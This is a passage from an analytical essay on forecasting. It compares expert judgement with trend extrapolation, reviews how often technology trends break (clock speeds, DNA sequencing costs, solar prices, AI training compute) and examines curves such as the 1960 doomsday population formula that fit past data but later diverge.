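Armstrong and Collopy tested the method on 104 annual economic and demographic series, using only data from before each forecast. The new weights made the forecasts more accurate on average. The gains were largest when the causal force was clear and when the researchers expected it to have a strong effect, as it often does over longer horizons. The method uses little judgement. The forecaster states a direction, and the rules set how much it affects the forecast, which limits the damage from an overconfident guess.

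The two researchers had already used causal forces in a larger system, rule-based forecasting, which weights extrapolations according to the features of the series and the forecaster's knowledge. *Rule-Based Forecasting*, by Armstrong, Adya and Collopy, reports that under ideal conditions the system's errors were one-third smaller than those of a plain average of the same extrapolations. These conditions include important and reliable knowledge of the subject, a strong trend, a long forecast horizon and a series regular enough to show clear patterns. When they were absent, the rules neither improved nor worsened the forecasts. A series that has just gone through a break is unlikely to be so regular, so forecasters may not get the largest gains when they most need them.

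Some series have causes that pull in opposite directions. Road deaths, for example, depend on how far people drive and on the number of deaths per kilometre. If driving grows by 3% a year and the death rate per kilometre falls by 5%, deaths fall by about 2% a year. A forecaster who knows that driving is about to stop growing can change that part and predict a fall of 5%. Armstrong (2005), in *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, tested this kind of split on 12 series. The typical error fell by more than half for the nine series that fully or partly met the conditions for using it, and changed little for the other three. Splitting a series this way turns a hunch into a small mechanistic model, but each part still needs its own forecast.

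### Judgement about technology

The closest test for energy costs is the comparison of six technologies mentioned earlier, in which both experts and fitted trends underestimated progress. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, took forecasts collected from experts in past years and used Moore's law and Wright's law to make forecasts from various past dates. They compared both sets with actual costs in 2019. The models' central forecasts were closer to the outcomes, and their ranges contained the outcomes more often.

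Meng and colleagues attribute the shared underestimate to likely structural change in the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. If so, judgement should have had an advantage in this regime change, because experts could have read about the new policies, while the fitted curves contained no information about them. The experts still did worse, perhaps because they didn't know about the policies when they answered, or knew but didn't realise how much production would grow. The test also has a small effective sample, because one policy can lower the cost of several technologies, and missing it then counts as several mistakes. In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the researchers caution that the test covers one period and a group of related technologies.

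Overconfidence may have made matters worse. Meng and colleagues found that experts generally gave narrower ranges for 2030 costs than the models did. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of past expert forecasts often find serious overconfidence, with too many outcomes falling outside the stated ranges. An expert who expects a regime change should widen the forecast range as well as move its centre, because past errors are then a less reliable guide to future ones.

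In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) scored published predictions about many technologies and examined nine features of the forecasts. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and short horizons better than long ones. The events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when. This supports using people to suggest what might happen and trends to estimate the date.

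A 2012 report for the US Department of Defense reached a similar conclusion about timing, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Carie Mullins, who wrote the report, also worked on the study by Fye and colleagues, so the two are not independent evidence.

Long-range judgement has sometimes been accurate. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, assessed several authors' 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020 and called their accuracy "respectably high". An older set of forecasts was less accurate. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that a panel judged fewer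 than half of them good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were correct, far more than in any other field. It is hard to tell how much of this success came from good judgement, because computing was improving along an unusually steady trend that Kahn and Wiener could have followed.

### Weak points in the track records

Vague wording makes these scores uncertain. Suppose 40 of 100 forecasts are clearly right, 30 clearly wrong and 30 too vague to score without interpretation. A strict judge would report 40% accuracy, a generous one would report 70%, and one who left out the vague forecasts would report 57%. Differences of this size could easily hide or create a gap between methods, especially if experts write vaguer forecasts than people who extend trends. Kott and Perconti warn that different ways of scoring make studies hard to compare, so their favourable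 result and Albright's less favourable one don't show that forecasters improved between the 1960s and the 1990s.

Fye and colleagues rated how much interpretation each forecast needed. Forecasts from government documents needed more than others but had similar success rates, so at least in that comparison, vague wording didn't noticeably raise the success rate.

Selective survival could do more harm and is harder to estimate. Reviewers can score only the forecasts they find, and people are more likely to preserve and cite a forecast that came true. If 20 of 100 forecasts are correct, and all 20 survive but only a quarter of the 80 wrong ones do, the success rate will appear to be 50% instead of 20%. Albright avoided this within Kahn and Wiener's list by scoring every forecast on it, but their book may have survived because parts of it turned out well. Neither problem necessarily favours judgement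 over trends, since people also forget failed trend forecasts.

Some of the apparent advantage of quantitative methods may also come from easier subjects. Forecasters tend to use these methods where long, regular data series exist, and computing has many of them. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, for reasons their data did not explain. Grove and Meehl avoided this problem by excluding studies in which the two methods predicted different cases. The energy comparison also avoids it, because experts and models forecast the same six technologies. Those two studies therefore deserve more weight than the general track records, and both favour formal methods.

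### What each kind of forecast leaves out

Anyone can rerun a formal forecast with a different assumption and see how much the answer changes. If the forecast fails, its author can look for the equation or input responsible. But it leaves out anything it has no variable for, and its stated range usually does too. For example, the equation still gives 84%, with the same apparent precision, after Professor X has broken a leg.

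An informal forecast can draw on a law passed yesterday, a conversation with an engineer or a similar case in another industry. But other people can't see how much each piece of evidence counted, and often the forecaster can't either. If an expert predicts slow progress in batteries and is wrong, the cause might be a mistaken fact, too much weight on a correct fact or bad luck. The expert may also give a different answer to the same question next month. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg found in 1970 that an equation fitted to clinicians' own past judgements usually predicted slightly better than the clinicians did, because it applied their rules consistently.

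Judgement can still supply the facts that a formula combines. In 1941, the psychologist Wittman predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy by adding up 30 ratings, many of them based on psychiatrists' impressions. Grove and Meehl's figures imply that this method was right for about 81% of the 343 patients, while the psychiatric staff's predictions were right for about 45%. The staff probably also helped judge the treatment's results, which should have favoured their predictions. The psychiatrists' impressions were useful, but the psychiatrists combined them badly.

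### Recording each adjustment

In a structured mixture, the forecaster starts from a base rate, the usual result in a group of similar cases, then separately writes down each reason for departing from it and how much difference it should make. Suppose the past trend implies that a solar panel's log cost will fall by 0.10 a year. The forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the government will end a subsidy, which would slow the fall by 0.03 a year, and a 20% chance that a new cell design will speed it up by 0.02.

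−0.10 + 0.7 × 0.03 − 0.2 × 0.02 = −0.083

The central forecast is that cost will fall to 44% of its present level after ten years, instead of 37%. If the government decides to keep the subsidy, anyone can remove that adjustment without redoing the whole forecast. Cotra also forecast AI time horizons by taking a figure from the trend and then adjusting it by judgement, so readers can score the two steps separately.

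Choosing the base rate already requires judgement. Grove and Meehl give the example of an insurer estimating a man's chance of dying within a year. The estimate depends on whether the insurer compares him with all men of 75, those who also have a damaged heart valve, or those who have the damaged valve but walk five miles a day. Ten yes-or-no facts would divide people into 1,024 groups, most of them too small to give a reliable rate. Someone forecasting the cost of a new battery must similarly choose whether to compare it with all technologies, most of which have roughly constant costs, or with the smaller group whose costs have fallen for decades.

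Forecasters can also use these records to decide how far to trust their adjustments. If outcomes have differed from the base rate by only half as much, on average, as the forecaster expected, future adjustments should be half as large. Fildes and colleagues built statistical corrections of this kind to remove the planners' optimism. Grove and Meehl's simpler advice is to accept that the formula generally does better than people do, and to overrule it only when the case is very clear.

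Learning the right correction takes many scored forecasts. A planner who adjusts dozens of sales forecasts every month will have enough within a year or two. Someone who forecasts the cost of one technology may see only a few regime changes in a career, and each may take a decade to score. Pooling records across forecasters and technologies would help, much as Farmer and Lafond pooled the errors of 53 cost trends, but only if forecasters record the trend's forecast before adjusting it.

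## How often technology trends break and whether breaks give warning

The case for extending trends depends largely on how often they break. If a serious break affects only one forecast in a hundred, preparing for one is hardly worthwhile. If breaks are common, it matters whether anyone can predict them, because neither a mechanistic model nor an expert can allow for a change that nobody expects.

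AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, made one of the few systematic counts of breaks in technology trends. It looked for sudden advances in other technologies to judge how likely one was in AI.

### Measuring jumps in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, including the height of buildings and the power of explosives. It measures each sudden advance by how many years ahead of the trend it came. For example, if a quantity that had been growing by 2 a year rises from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate and is 95 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts counted jumps of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years large. It called a jump robust if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from a well-established trend.

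| Type of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 |
| 10 years or more, robust | 20 | 16 |
| 100 years or more, robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 large, robust jumps, because one event could move several trends. The events, described in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), are the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile, and a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than earlier materials.

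Measuring jumps in years of progress makes small advances look large when a trend is nearly flat. The Washington Monument was only about nine metres taller than the previous record holder, a medieval cathedral, but it counts as a jump of more than 100 years. If a technology's cost halves every year, a ten-year jump requires the cost to fall by a factor of about 1,000 at once. The size of a jump also depends on the curve assumed for the trend. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

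### From a count to a rate

Averaged across the trends, a large, robust jump occurred in about 0.1% of years. At that rate, a 20-year forecast has about a 2% chance of encountering one. The chance is probably lower for an ordinary trend, because AI Impacts chose its trends partly by how likely they seemed to contain a jump. It selected them from about ninety suggestions of sudden progress, some collected through a public bounty. AI Impacts acknowledges in *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* that this process probably skews the sample heavily towards large jumps, and it treats its rates as a loose upper bound for similar trends.

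However, the bound covers only sudden leaps, and a forecaster would also want to know about trends that stall or steepen. AI Impacts counted only progress that came early, so it left out stalls. It also compared each new figure with the one before, so a trend that steepens counts only if a single step is at least ten years ahead.

Jumps were most common in measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship. The 16 such trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Nuclear weapons, for example, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per kilogram of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in the cost of a given explosive effect. This is mildly encouraging for people who extend cost trends, since cost is close to what buyers care about. But the study includes few cost measures, and their data are poor.

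A jump may also be the start of faster progress. Grace found a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that conduct without resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the ceramics arrived and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. Other jumps were followed by long pauses. Shipbuilders apparently took forty years to build a larger ship than the Great Eastern, and nobody built anything taller than the highest pyramid for nearly four thousand years.

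Grace calls the link between jumps and new slopes a quick observation that needs checking, and sparse data could explain part of it. If nobody had measured superconductors for the first ten years of the faster progress, the next record would have been 57 degrees higher, equal to 139 years of progress at the old rate, and the change in slope would have looked like a jump. Still, someone who sees a sudden advance has some reason to expect faster progress afterwards. A random walk with drift keeps nearly the old slope after a jump, so it doesn't account for this.

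### Processor clocks

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it takes each second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps. In 2001 the chip industry's joint roadmap forecast a rise from 1.7 GHz that year to 6.7 GHz in 2007, 11.5 GHz in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016, according to Kahng's (2002) slides, *ITRS-2001 Overview*. Clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s, and fast desktop processors in 2016 ran at about 4 GHz, a seventh of the forecast. The roadmap's figures were partly targets, and its editors marked those that nobody yet knew how to meet.

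Clock speeds had risen because of Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. When chip makers shrank a transistor's dimensions by 30%, they could fit about twice as many on the same area, and each could switch about 1.4 times as fast. They also lowered the voltage by 30%. The energy a transistor uses each time it switches is proportional to its capacitance times the square of the voltage. Capacitance shrinks in proportion to the transistor's dimensions, so the energy fell to 0.7 × 0.7², or about a third of its old value. The table shows the effect of one such shrink, with the old value of each quantity set to 1.

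| Quantity | Voltage falls 30%, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Switches per second | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| Transistors per area | 2.04 | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| Power per area | 1.00 | 2.04 | 1.43 |

Chips became faster without getting hotter as long as their voltage fell. Once it stopped falling, each round of shrinking the transistors and raising the clock speed roughly doubled the heat. Three rounds would have taken a 100-watt chip to about 850 watts, and Horowitz (2014) puts the limit for a quiet office computer at around 100 watts.

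The voltage stopped falling because transistors that switch at a lower voltage leak more current when they are off. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) adds that the insulating layer inside each transistor leaked once it was less than seven atoms thick. A new insulating material solved that problem, so transistors kept shrinking, though more slowly from about 2014. Chip makers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. Total work per second therefore kept rising, as Horowitz explains, but programs that can't divide their work among processors gained much less. *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography* (2019) reports that chips kept becoming more valuable to users as the shrinking slowed, partly because of better materials and circuit design. In 2005, forecasts of clock speed failed badly, while forecasts of transistor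 counts were little affected.

Engineers had known about the limit for decades. Dennard's 1974 paper mentions the leakage problem, and a 1995 paper he wrote with two colleagues explains it in detail. The forum comment *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* cites both papers and concludes that people in the industry were much less sure whether anyone would find a way around the limit. Forecasters also could not have used the warning to date the break. Intel's leading processor ran at 0.002 GHz in 1974 and at 3.8 GHz in 2004, so a forecaster who expected the trend to stop in 1974 would have underestimated the 2004 speed by a factor of 1,900.

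By the time the limit arrived, the physics was more useful. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) reworked the scaling rules for a constant voltage. The 2007 edition of the roadmap then assumed a fixed power limit and clock speed growth of at most 25% per chip generation.

### DNA sequencing

The US National Human Genome Research Institute has recorded what its sequencing centres spend to read one human genome. The cost fell from $95 million in September 2001 to $7.1 million in October 2007, halving about every 20 months. At that rate, it would have been $1.3 million in October 2011. The actual cost was about $7,700, lower by a factor of 170.

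The centres had switched from Sanger sequencing, which reads relatively few DNA fragments at a time, to machines that read millions at once, and the institute's figures reflect the change from January 2008. After 2011 the cost fell more slowly again, halving every 18 months to reach about $1,250 in October 2015. The break therefore looks more like a one-time drop spread over four years than a lasting change in the rate of decline. A forecaster who had fitted a new trend to those four years alone would have predicted that a genome would cost about $8 in 2015.

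AI Impacts' measure would show no jump here. The institute published figures every three months, and even the largest drop from one figure to the next put the cost less than two years ahead of the old trend.

In 2004 the institute began funding new methods to achieve a fall of this size, with goals of $100,000 per genome in five years and $1,000 in ten. The cost passed $100,000 in 2009, on schedule, whereas extending the 2001–2004 trend would have given about $1.3 million for that year. The cost reached $1,000 several years late. But funding agencies choose goals partly to encourage researchers, and many such goals fail. The new machines were better evidence of the coming fall, and the first went on sale in 2005, more than two years before the institute's cost figures showed any effect.

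### Solar modules during the silicon shortage

Solar modules stopped getting cheaper in 2004. Bazilian, Onyeji and colleagues, in *Re-considering the Economics of Photovoltaic Power*, report that the price stayed at $3.50 to $4.00 a watt until late 2008. Refined silicon was scarce, and German and Spanish subsidies let developers pay the high price. The price trend broke even though manufacturers' costs kept falling.

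Nemet (2009), in *Interim monitoring of cost dynamics for publicly supported energy technologies*, proposed a test to help governments decide whether to keep paying for a technology that no longer seemed to be improving. He fitted experience curves to different periods of past data and used two measures to check whether recent costs fell within the range that earlier forecasts implied. The costs of wind power did, but those of solar power did not. The estimated cost of the subsidies needed to meet a target varied more than tenfold depending on which period he used.

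By the time the journal accepted the paper in October 2008, Spain had abruptly ended its subsidy scheme and new silicon supplies were reaching the market. The module price fell to about $2.00 in 2009. The test correctly detected that solar prices had left their expected range, but such a test can't show whether a departure will last. That depended on how soon new silicon plants would open and how much profit manufacturers could give up. *Global Photovoltaic Market Trend Analysis* (2009) reports that New Energy Finance, a research firm that compared planned supply with demand, forecast in October 2008 that prices would fall by up to 35% the next year. A 35% fall from $4.00 gives $2.60, which was too high but much closer than the $3.60 from a random walk with a 10% decline.

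The industry had worried about silicon supply for years before the shortage. PV Tech's *Photovoltaic industry 2009* describes a panic in 1995, when the price of scrap silicon nearly doubled. Anyone who forecast a lasting shortage then would have been about nine years early.

By early 2012 the price had returned to the old curve. Bazilian and colleagues calculate that an experience curve starting from $3.00 in 2003 would have implied $1.01 by then, and actual prices in April 2012 were between $0.85 and $1.01 for the main types. They made this calculation afterwards, knowing how much the industry had produced, and a glut may have pushed prices below a sustainable level. Even so, the experience curve came closer to actual prices than a random walk, which would have given about $2.70.

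### The growth of training compute

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the computing power used to train 123 notable AI systems since the 1950s. The amount used doubled about every 20 months until around 2010 and about every six months afterwards. Over ten years, the old trend gives a 64-fold increase and the new one about a million-fold increase.

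This break has lasted. In a 2024 update, Epoch AI estimated that training compute had grown four to five times a year since 2010, or doubled every five to six months. The trend in the price of computing did not break in the same way. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power of graphics chips per dollar doubles roughly every two and a half years, which accounts for only about four of the twenty doublings in training compute in a decade. Most of the rest came from developers spending more and running more chips for longer.

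Spending on neural networks rose because the results had begun to justify the expense. AlexNet, an image-recognition program that won a contest in 2012, led many companies to invest. AI Impacts does not count it as a jump, because its accuracy was less than ten years ahead of the previous trend. A forecaster who tracked only accuracy would therefore have had little reason to expect a change in spending.

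Researchers described the break well after it began. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Over the following five years, compute would grow about 200 times as much at that rate as it would if it doubled every six months. They had correctly recognised a new trend, but they overestimated its growth rate because they relied on a few years of record-breaking systems.

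### Where a warning could come from

Of the four breaks, only the end of rising processor clock speeds followed from a physical limit that engineers had published long before. Such limits are useful only if the theory behind them is right. In 1957, physicists developed a theory of superconductivity that they believed ruled it out above about 30 kelvin, but in 1987 ceramics superconducted above 90 kelvin. Solar power costs likewise fell below their assumed minimums.

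A forecaster can sometimes see a new technique coming by watching a narrower trend. Grace gives the example of the intercontinental missile. An unpowered missile has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, many times faster than any aircraft of the 1950s. Rockets were gaining speed faster than aircraft, so anyone following both could have predicted that the speed record for sending a weapon across the ocean would jump as soon as rockets had the range. Aircraft had overtaken ships in the same way in 1919, after years of being fast enough but unable to fly far enough. The new sequencing machines gave a similar signal between 2005 and 2008.

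The people who chose these examples already knew which technique would win. Many rival techniques improve quickly for a while and then stall, and nobody has counted how many looked as promising as rockets did in 1950. It is also easy to underestimate how much false alarms weaken a warning. Suppose a trend breaks in 2% of years, and warnings precede half of the breaks but also appear in 10% of the years without one. A warning then raises the chance of a break in the coming year from 2% to only about 9%.

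### What a proper base rate would need

To measure how often trends break, researchers would have to choose the series before looking at their shapes, and include technologies that stopped improving or that people stopped measuring. Existing studies rarely do this. AI Impacts looked for jumps, while Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies whose costs had fallen over the whole record. *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve Analyses*, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, examines changes in how fast costs fall as production grows. Government programmes promoted all eight of its technologies, so it can't show how common such changes are among technologies in general, though it can help explain them.

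The count would also need one rule for fitting the old trend, using only the data available at the time, and separate totals for jumps, slowdowns, accelerations and breaks that later reversed. The solar plateau is a serious break when viewed over five years but almost disappears over ten.

Even a careful count would be imprecise. If the true rate were 2% a year, 50 independent technologies followed for 20 years would produce about 20 breaks, and chance alone could put the measured rate anywhere from about 1% to 3%. Technologies also share shocks such as an oil crisis, which increases the uncertainty. Twenty years is also a short record, because statistical tests can need decades of yearly data to confirm a moderate change in slope.

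## Curves that fit the past equally well but diverge later

Forecasters often choose the curve that fits past data best, but this method doesn't work when the curves are nearly identical over the period the data cover. Taagepera (2014), in *A world population growth model*, fitted two formulas to estimates of world population since the year 400. Until 1900 the formulas differ by less than 0.8%, far less than the uncertainty in the estimates. The first then reaches infinity in 1980, while the second levels off at 10.2 billion.

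Taagepera chose the second formula's constants knowing the population up to 2010. A forecaster in 1900 would have had no statistical reason to prefer it, and might have preferred the first because it is simpler, with three constants instead of five.

### Friday 13 November 2026

The best-known forecast of this kind came from three staff members in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and fitted this formula:

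N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the population and t is the year. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the curve is almost exactly a hyperbola. It reaches infinity at 2026.87, or Friday 13 November 2026. The margin of error was 5.5 years in either direction, so giving an exact day was mostly for effect. The estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve.

The formula had a theory behind it. In most species, a larger population means more competition for food, so growth slows. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate, which may make a larger population better at keeping its members alive. They therefore assumed that the growth rate rises with the population:

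growth rate = a₀ × N^(1/k)

The data gave k = 0.99, so a population twice as large grows about twice as fast.

The 1960 paper "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" claimed that its predicted date for infinite world population was stable. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the population data of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Extended backwards, however, the formula puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

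The table compares the formula with population figures from Infoplease's *Total Population of the World by Decade, 1950-2050*, which credits them to the United Nations.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Formula's growth in the previous ten years | Actual growth in the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 15% | 19% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 17% | 22% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 21% | 20% |
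| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 27% | 19% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 37% | 15% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 59% | 14% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 143% | 12% |

In 1975 the formula gave 3.6 billion, but the actual population was about 4.1 billion, ahead of the curve. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists follow-up articles including "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the population was still ahead in 1994.

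The growth rate fell below the formula's prediction before the population did. The formula predicted growth of 1.8% in 1972 and 2.4% in 1985. World Bank figures in FRED's *Population, Total for World* show growth of about 2.1% a year for most of the 1960s and 2.0% in 1972, so a forecaster comparing growth rates in 1975 would still have found the world growing faster than the formula implied. The only sign that the formula might fail was that the rate had stopped rising. By 1985 a United Nations report put the rate at 1.65%, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Population in 15 years 6.1 billion*, well below the formula's figure. The population stayed above the curve for about another decade because faster growth in earlier years had put it ahead.

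### What a demographer could have known in 1960

The formula failed because of the demographic transition, in which better food, sanitation and medicine first reduce deaths, so the population grows faster. Later, couples have fewer children and growth slows. World population growth peaked at 2.3% in 1963, according to Our World in Data. *Population When You Were Born* uses United Nations data to calculate an average of 5.31 children per woman that year and 2.23 in 2026.

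Simple arithmetic was enough to show in 1960 that the formula would fail within decades. World population growth equals births minus deaths. Von Foerster and colleagues estimated that halving the birth rate would stop growth, so there were about two births for every death. With growth of nearly 2% a year, there must have been almost 4 births a year for every 100 people. Even if nobody died, the population could not have grown by more than 4% a year unless women had more children. The formula's growth rate passes 4% in 2002 and reaches 14% in 2020. Even with no deaths, if a quarter of the population were women of childbearing age, more than half of them would have had to give birth in 2020.

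The demographer would also have known that birth rates had already fallen in Europe and North America as people became richer and healthier. A forecaster who looked only at world totals could not have seen this, because those totals also included the fast-growing countries.

Professional demographers already used a method that accounted for births and deaths separately. In 1958 the United Nations projected a population of 6.28 billion for 2000, 3.6% higher than the estimate of 6.06 billion in the National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000). The hyperbola was about 14% too high for the same year. According to the National Research Council, the demographers succeeded because most people alive at a given date are still alive three or four decades later, errors for different countries partly cancel out, and demographers had become reasonably good at predicting broad trends in births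 and deaths.

One accurate projection of world population makes the method look more reliable than it was. A 1968 projection of the population in 2000 was 7% too high, and 30-year projections for individual countries were off by 17% on average. Our World in Data cites a study that found projections from the 1950s were often off by more than 10%. Demographers expected fertility to fall but could not say how quickly.

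Demographers had the same trouble predicting the ceiling. *The Prospects for a Stationary World Population* (Scientific American, 1973) described a middle projection in which the population levelled off at 8.4 billion by 2100. The world had 8.2 billion people in 2024, according to the United Nations (2024), which now expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The population will probably pass 8.4 billion before 2030. Because demographers knew the mechanism, they correctly predicted that growth would slow, which the hyperbola did not, but their estimates of the population at which growth would end still differed by billions.

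Von Foerster and colleagues stated under their title that the date depended on growth keeping to the pattern of the previous two thousand years. Time reported that von Foerster used the equation to draw attention to the need for birth control. Many demographers treated it as a joke, according to a 1961 letter by the demographer Ansley Coale, described in Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*. When the date arrived, IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reported that the birth rate was slightly less than half its 1960 level. That is roughly the change the paper recommended, but the population is still growing because deaths have fallen too.

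### The growth of the world economy

Models of long-run economic growth raise the same problem. Many of them use some version of this equation, where Y is the size of the population or the economy:

growth rate = s × Y^B

If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is greater than 0, the growth rate rises with Y, and Y reaches infinity at a definite date. Von Foerster's fit implies a B of about 1.01, and Taagepera's fit to the years before 1900 implies 1.43. Researchers disagree about whether one positive value of B describes all of history. Some AI timeline models use similar accelerating curves.

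The economist Michael Kremer gave the equation an economic basis in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that each person is equally likely to have a useful idea and that everyone can use an idea once someone has had it. Technology therefore improves at a rate proportional to the population:

growth rate of technology = g × P

For most of history, he also assumed, people had more children whenever technology raised their income, until income per person fell back to subsistence level. If a 1% improvement in technology supports c% more people, then

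growth rate of population = c × g × P

This is the equation above with B equal to 1, so population grows hyperbolically.

Some of Kremer's evidence doesn't come from fitting a curve. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from the rest of the world. By 1500 the larger regions generally had denser populations and better technology, as the theory implies. But there are only about five cases, and climate or the available plants and animals could explain some of the differences.

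His model doesn't lead to infinity, because he added a demographic transition. Once technology improves faster than the population can grow, incomes rise, and richer people have fewer children. If the population then stops growing, technology improves at a constant rate, and the economy grows exponentially.

Robin Hanson, also an economist, explained the same history without hyperbolic growth. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he divided it into hunting, farming and industry, each with its own constant growth rate. Each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew roughly a hundred times as fast as the one before.

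The sum of a few exponentials can look like a hyperbola. Suppose an old sector of the economy grows by 0.1% a year, and a new one, 1% of its size, grows by 3%. The whole economy grows by about 0.13% a year at first, and by about 1.5% after about 160 years, when the two sectors are equal in size. Throughout this period growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, as it does in hyperbolic growth. Growth then levels off near 3%, while a hyperbola fitted to the first 160 years reaches infinity at a finite date.

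Hanson suggested that if the pattern of growth modes continues, a new mode might begin within the next century, in which the economy doubles in days. He called the evidence for this weak because it depends on only two earlier changes of mode.

David Roodman, in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), estimated B from figures for world output since 10,000 BCE. He included random shocks with lasting effects, much as Farmer and Lafond did for technology costs, so he could measure how surprising each period's growth was, given the periods before it. He found a positive B, and his central estimate put infinite output in 2047. He took the result as a sign that the world economy may be unstable over long periods, and didn't expect output to become infinite. He also noted that growth since about 1970 had been slower than his model predicted.

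In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that population and output figures for early history are mostly guesses. Without them, the main evidence for acceleration is the industrial revolution, which could have been a single event rather than part of a long-running pattern.

The population figures that Taagepera compiled support this. Estimates range from 1 million to 10 million for 10,000 BCE and from 5 million to 10 million for 5000 BCE, so the population could have grown tenfold or halved in between. The average estimates also show a long interruption in growth. In them, the population doubles from 50 million to 100 million between 1000 and 500 BCE but barely changes between the years 1 and 400. From 400 to 1000, it grows at a rate that would double it in about 1,200 years. With B near 1, it should have grown about four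 times as fast as it did between 1000 and 500 BCE, because it was about four times as large as in 1000 BCE, but it grew less than half as fast. The earlier figures are too rough to refute the hyperbola, but they support it only weakly.

Recent growth hasn't settled the question either. World output grew by more than 5% a year in the 1960s and by about 3% in the 2010s. Kremer's model explains a slowdown through the demographic transition. In Hanson's, growth should stay roughly constant until a new mode begins, and Roodman's allows for a few slow decades by chance. An economist would need many separate histories of the world economy to distinguish the three models, and only one exists.

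### How noise hides a ceiling

A forecaster who rejects the hyperbola and chooses a logistic curve has a similar difficulty. The ceiling determines the long-run forecast, but it has little effect on the early data. The logistic formula is

y = K / (1 + e^(r(m − t)))

Long before the midpoint m, the 1 in the denominator is tiny compared with the other term. Leaving it out gives the exponential curve that the logistic follows at first:

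exponential = K × e^(r(t − m))

Write x for e^(r(t − m)). The exponential is then Kx, and the logistic is Kx / (1 + x). Dividing the second by the first gives

logistic / exponential = 1 / (1 + x) = 1 − y/K

The last step holds because y/K equals x / (1 + x). The logistic curve is therefore below its early exponential by a fraction equal to its share of the ceiling. It is 1% lower at 1% of the ceiling and 10% lower at 10%.

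Suppose a quantity stands at 10 today. If its ceiling is 100, it is now 10% below the exponential curve it followed early on. If its ceiling is 1,000, it is only 1% below. A forecaster has to detect this present difference of about 9% to know whether the quantity can grow another tenfold or hundredfold. Measurement error can easily be larger than that, as it was in METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon.

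The next table shows how fast the error grows when r is 0.3, so that growth starts at about 35% a year.

| Year | Share of the ceiling | Exponential divided by actual value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.01 |
| 8 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 15 | 50% | 2 |
| 23 | 90% | 10 |

In year 8, the data are only 10% below the early exponential, but extending that exponential another 15 years gives a forecast ten times too high. By the time the gap is obvious, in year 15, the quantity has reached half its ceiling and can only double again. A forecaster can fit the curve to growth rates instead, but when the quantity is at 10% of its ceiling, its growth rate has also fallen by only 10%, and yearly noise usually hides a change that small.

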